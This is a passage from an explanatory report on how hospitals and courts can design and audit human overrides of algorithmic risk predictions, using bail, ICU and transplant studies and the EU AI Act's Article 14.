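The successful judges differed from the others in their use of information that the algorithm did not use. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded data. The successful judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they were adding useful information. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, so their departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. These less successful judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk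 defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they put more weight on race and other demographic factors, while the successful judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The judges generally decided before the hearing and without speaking to the defendant, so most of this information came from a written report. An AI that read the whole report might have removed much of the best judges' advantage. Similarly, an AI that reads a patient's chart may remove some of a doctor's advantage.

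In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection followed an algorithm's recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. Public pressure therefore did not make the judges use the algorithm better.

### Overrides that need grounds

Requiring clinicians to have high confidence or name a fact supporting the override should filter out careless overrides, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The Philadelphia results suggest that a confidence rule can work for predictions of death within six months but fail for predictions of death in the hospital.

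The bail study shows a weakness in the named-fact rule. A judge who detained someone because of an out-of-state address could have satisfied the rule by truthfully naming a fact that the algorithm lacked. A hospital should therefore also check whether past overrides based on the same kind of fact were right. Overrides of the original SAPS II based on drug overdose would have passed this test, but those based on a vague remark that the patient "looks unwell" might not have.

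Reviewers can also satisfy a reporting rule without thinking more carefully about their decisions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes sentencing in Virginia, where judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside an official range. For low-risk offenders, the state widened that range to include alternatives to prison, so judges could follow or ignore the risk tool's recommendation without explaining either choice. Even when a rule requires reasons, people can invent them afterward to suit whoever will read them. The paper cites research that distinguishes this kind of justification from telling people before they decide that they must justify their choice to someone whose views they don't know.

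Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes accepting the AI's prediction the easier choice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations to judges. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they changed the negative consequences a judge could face for a decision. A hospital could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

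### Recording the human's prediction first

If doctors write down a prediction before seeing the AI's, there is an independent prediction to audit. The AI's advice can still influence their final answer. In the simulated ICU, doctors chose a dose first, yet they still moved about as far toward unsafe advice as toward safe advice. People can also hold too firmly to their first answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Neither experiment establishes whether this design leads to better final decisions than showing people the AI's output at the start, so the independent prediction is the stronger reason to use it.

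A blend combines the reviewer's judgment with the AI's statistically, instead of letting the reviewer make the final revision. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, combining independent judgments this way is a well-documented method of outperforming both humans and AI. SUPPORT is one example, and another comes from organ transplantation. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues predicted which kidney, liver and heart recipients at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona would return to the hospital within 30 days. The experts predicted less accurately than the algorithm and tended to overestimate risk. But when the researchers gave the algorithm a representation of the experts' judgments as an extra input, it performed better than either the experts or the algorithm alone.

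This differs from averaging because the algorithm can learn how much the human estimate adds to the patient's other data. Dean and colleagues show that the benefit shrinks when the human's predictions closely follow the algorithm's or are only weakly related to the outcome. A hospital would also have to re-estimate the weights whenever the developer updated the AI.

Blending has practical problems too. Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, points out that collecting clinicians' predictions is laborious and adds to their workload, though a form built into the electronic record would help. Clinicians could also learn to exaggerate their predictions. Suppose the AI predicts a 40% risk, the doctor believes the risk is 60%, and the formula gives the doctor's prediction a weight of one quarter. An honest answer produces 45%, while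 an answer of 100% produces 55%, which is closer to the doctor's own estimate. Such exaggeration makes the formula fail because its weights came from honest predictions.

### Second reviewers and one-way rules

Having a second reviewer settle disagreements between the algorithm and the first reviewer concentrates effort on cases where one of them must be wrong, but it misses the errors they share. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, they disagreed on 200, and the algorithm was right in 110 of those cases and the reviewer in 90. A second reviewer who settles all 200 must be right more than 55% of the time to improve on the algorithm alone. If the second reviewer is right 65% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would lower it to 79% on average.

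The evidence on who should review predictions is mixed. A second junior doctor's estimate was a useful check in the 1990 study, but most of the death predictions that a nurse's veto would have blocked in Philadelphia were correct. Senior reviewers may also defend the algorithm, and a supervisor who nearly always sides with it adds delay and corrects almost no errors. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined US immigration detention after June 2017, when the government's risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

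One-way rules are easy to implement and suit cases where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as the Toronto figures showed for warnings. The direction of an override also affects whether anyone can detect mistakes later. In the bail study, pretrial officers recommended overrides, with a supervisor's approval, in about 8% of cases, nearly always toward detention. Detained people have little chance to miss court or commit a new offense outside, so most of the evidence needed to check these overrides never appeared. When an override toward release goes wrong, it can be embarrassing, but the court finds out. In intensive care, a rule that allows overrides only toward a prediction of survival has the same advantage, because treatment continues and the staff see what happens. However, some patients then receive burdensome treatment that cannot save them.

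No study has compared all six designs on the same cases. For predictions given as percentages, blending has the best direct support. For yes-or-no decisions, the evidence favors recording the human's prediction first, then limiting overrides by direction or by type of fact, using an audit to set the limits.

### How to audit overrides

To audit human review, a hospital needs to record the AI's prediction and the reviewer's independent prediction before anyone knows the outcome. It also needs to record the final prediction, the reason for any override, and later the outcome and any decision to limit treatment. Without the independent prediction, the hospital cannot tell whether a reviewer already agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

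The hospital should then score the overridden cases separately, since a reviewer's overall accuracy mostly reflects cases where the two agreed. It should also separate the two directions. Suppose that a hospital finds 100 overrides:

| Override | Cases | Right, as recorded | Right, if all who died after withdrawal would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will die" changed to "will survive" | 60 | 39 (65%) | 44 (73%) |
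| "Will survive" changed to "will die" | 40 | 28 (70%) | 12 (30%) |

Overall, 67% of the overrides appear correct, and the rate is slightly higher for those that changed a prediction from survival to death. But if withdrawing life support caused many of the deaths, only 30% of the overrides toward death may have been correct. Even 70% would be below the 80% needed if wrongly predicting death is four times as bad as wrongly predicting survival. This hospital should allow overrides toward survival but not toward death.

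The bail study had a similar gap in its data, because nobody knew what the detained defendants would have done if released. Simple limits, calculated by assuming that all or none of them would have misbehaved, were too wide to be useful. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers could estimate how an algorithm would have performed because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct among 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% if the court followed an algorithm that released the whole group. Repeating this at different scores shows how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

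Hospitals might use a design similar to the one used in court where patients are treated by whichever attending is on duty. Outcomes among patients of doctors who rarely withdraw life support would provide evidence about how similar patients, from whom other doctors withdrew it, might have fared if it had continued. The comparison would be less clean than in court because several doctors usually care for the same ICU patient.

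Auditing individual doctors is harder still. To have an 80% chance of showing that a doctor's overrides are right more than half the time, a hospital needs about 30 overrides from that doctor if 75% of the doctor's overrides are right in the long run, and about 190 if 60% are. At one override a week, collecting 190 would take nearly four years. The bail judges averaged about 110 overrides each, and Angelova and colleagues still found most estimates for single judges too imprecise to rely on. A hospital will usually learn more by pooling overrides from many doctors and grouping them by the reason given.

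### Feeding the results back

Reviewers can learn from an audit only if they see its results. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. Combinations did somewhat better with such feedback, and the difference was largest when the AI also explained its output:

| | *g* against the better of the two alone |
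|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback may let people learn which explanations go with correct answers. But no study had randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn poorly from late or noisy feedback, and much of the feedback in intensive care is late or noisy. Telling a doctor that a prediction of death was correct when the patient died after life support was withdrawn could teach unjustified pessimism.

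A hospital can also use overrides to revise the AI. Singh and colleagues propose logging whether a clinician accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation, what the clinician did instead, and what happened to the patient. Modifications are especially informative because they suggest the AI's recommendation was nearly right and indicate in which direction to adjust it.

The proposal gives more weight to capable clinicians. In an illustrative example, experienced internists override a recommendation to start a heart failure drug 15% of the time, while early-career nurse practitioners override it 80% of the time because they have never prescribed the drug. An AI that learned equally from both groups could stop recommending a good treatment, a problem Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

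A weakness of their remedy is that the system would rate a clinician's capability partly by how well its current model predicts that clinician's choices, so a doctor who often overrides predictions because of unrecorded information could look incapable. Singh and colleagues would check the finished model against the outcomes of patients left out of its training, but they acknowledge that outcomes may be missing and that sicker patients may get different treatment.

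The researchers identify other risks. If the most capable clinicians share a bias, giving them more weight strengthens it. If clinicians accept recommendations out of habit, this still counts as approval in the AI system. And once the AI stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The researchers suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the AI now ranks low and comparing its advice with outside guidelines.

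These risks matter less when the AI predicts death than when it recommends treatment, because the hospital eventually learns who died and so doesn't have to train the AI to imitate the reviewer. Overrides are then mainly useful for identifying missing inputs, such as drug overdose, which the original SAPS II did not include.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Providers must also supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them safely. The design must help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

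These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Medical devices fall under the later date, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

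Article 14 guarantees the power to override an algorithm but does not require anyone to measure whether overrides help. A court in which 90% of judges made worse decisions than the algorithm could still satisfy the clause on overrides. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the respiratory failure experiment, telling clinicians beforehand how to read a withheld score did not prevent the extra missed treatments.

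A hospital could probably reconcile blends and one-way rules with the power to override in any situation by fixing how staff calculate and record the prediction while leaving the treating doctor free to act against it. The article also says that its measures should be proportionate. It requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

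### Weaker reviewers and missing outcomes

In most of the intensive care studies, the doctors were about as good as the algorithm. Letting reviewers override the AI freely becomes harder to defend as the AI's advantage over them grows, because more of the disagreements then come from the reviewer's mistakes. The loss of 0.54 when the AI was better alone is the most direct evidence of this. *Confirmation bias* also cites a study in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike those it had learned from, where human help might seem most valuable.

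A weaker reviewer can still contribute, as the transplant experts did when the algorithm used their judgments as an input. People can also take on a separate part of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work between the human and the AI, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. In a hospital, a nurse who could not improve on the AI's percentage might still notice that it had used another patient's blood test. Checking a fact requires less skill than judging the prediction, and the nurse can report the error and request a new prediction without choosing the number.

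Missing outcomes are a more serious obstacle. The bail researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done only because they knew what released ones did. Without outcomes, a hospital cannot set the weights for a blend of human and algorithmic predictions, identify the types of override that work or give reviewers useful feedback. Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute, since they may all make the same error.

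A hospital can add test cases with known answers to the cases reviewers see, as in the respiratory failure experiment. This measures whether reviewers catch mistakes that experts can already identify. It does not help where the AI is better than every available expert, because nobody can write the answer key. Sepsis treatment has no agreed best dose, so a hospital can test whether doctors stop extreme doses, but not whether their smaller changes to the dose help.
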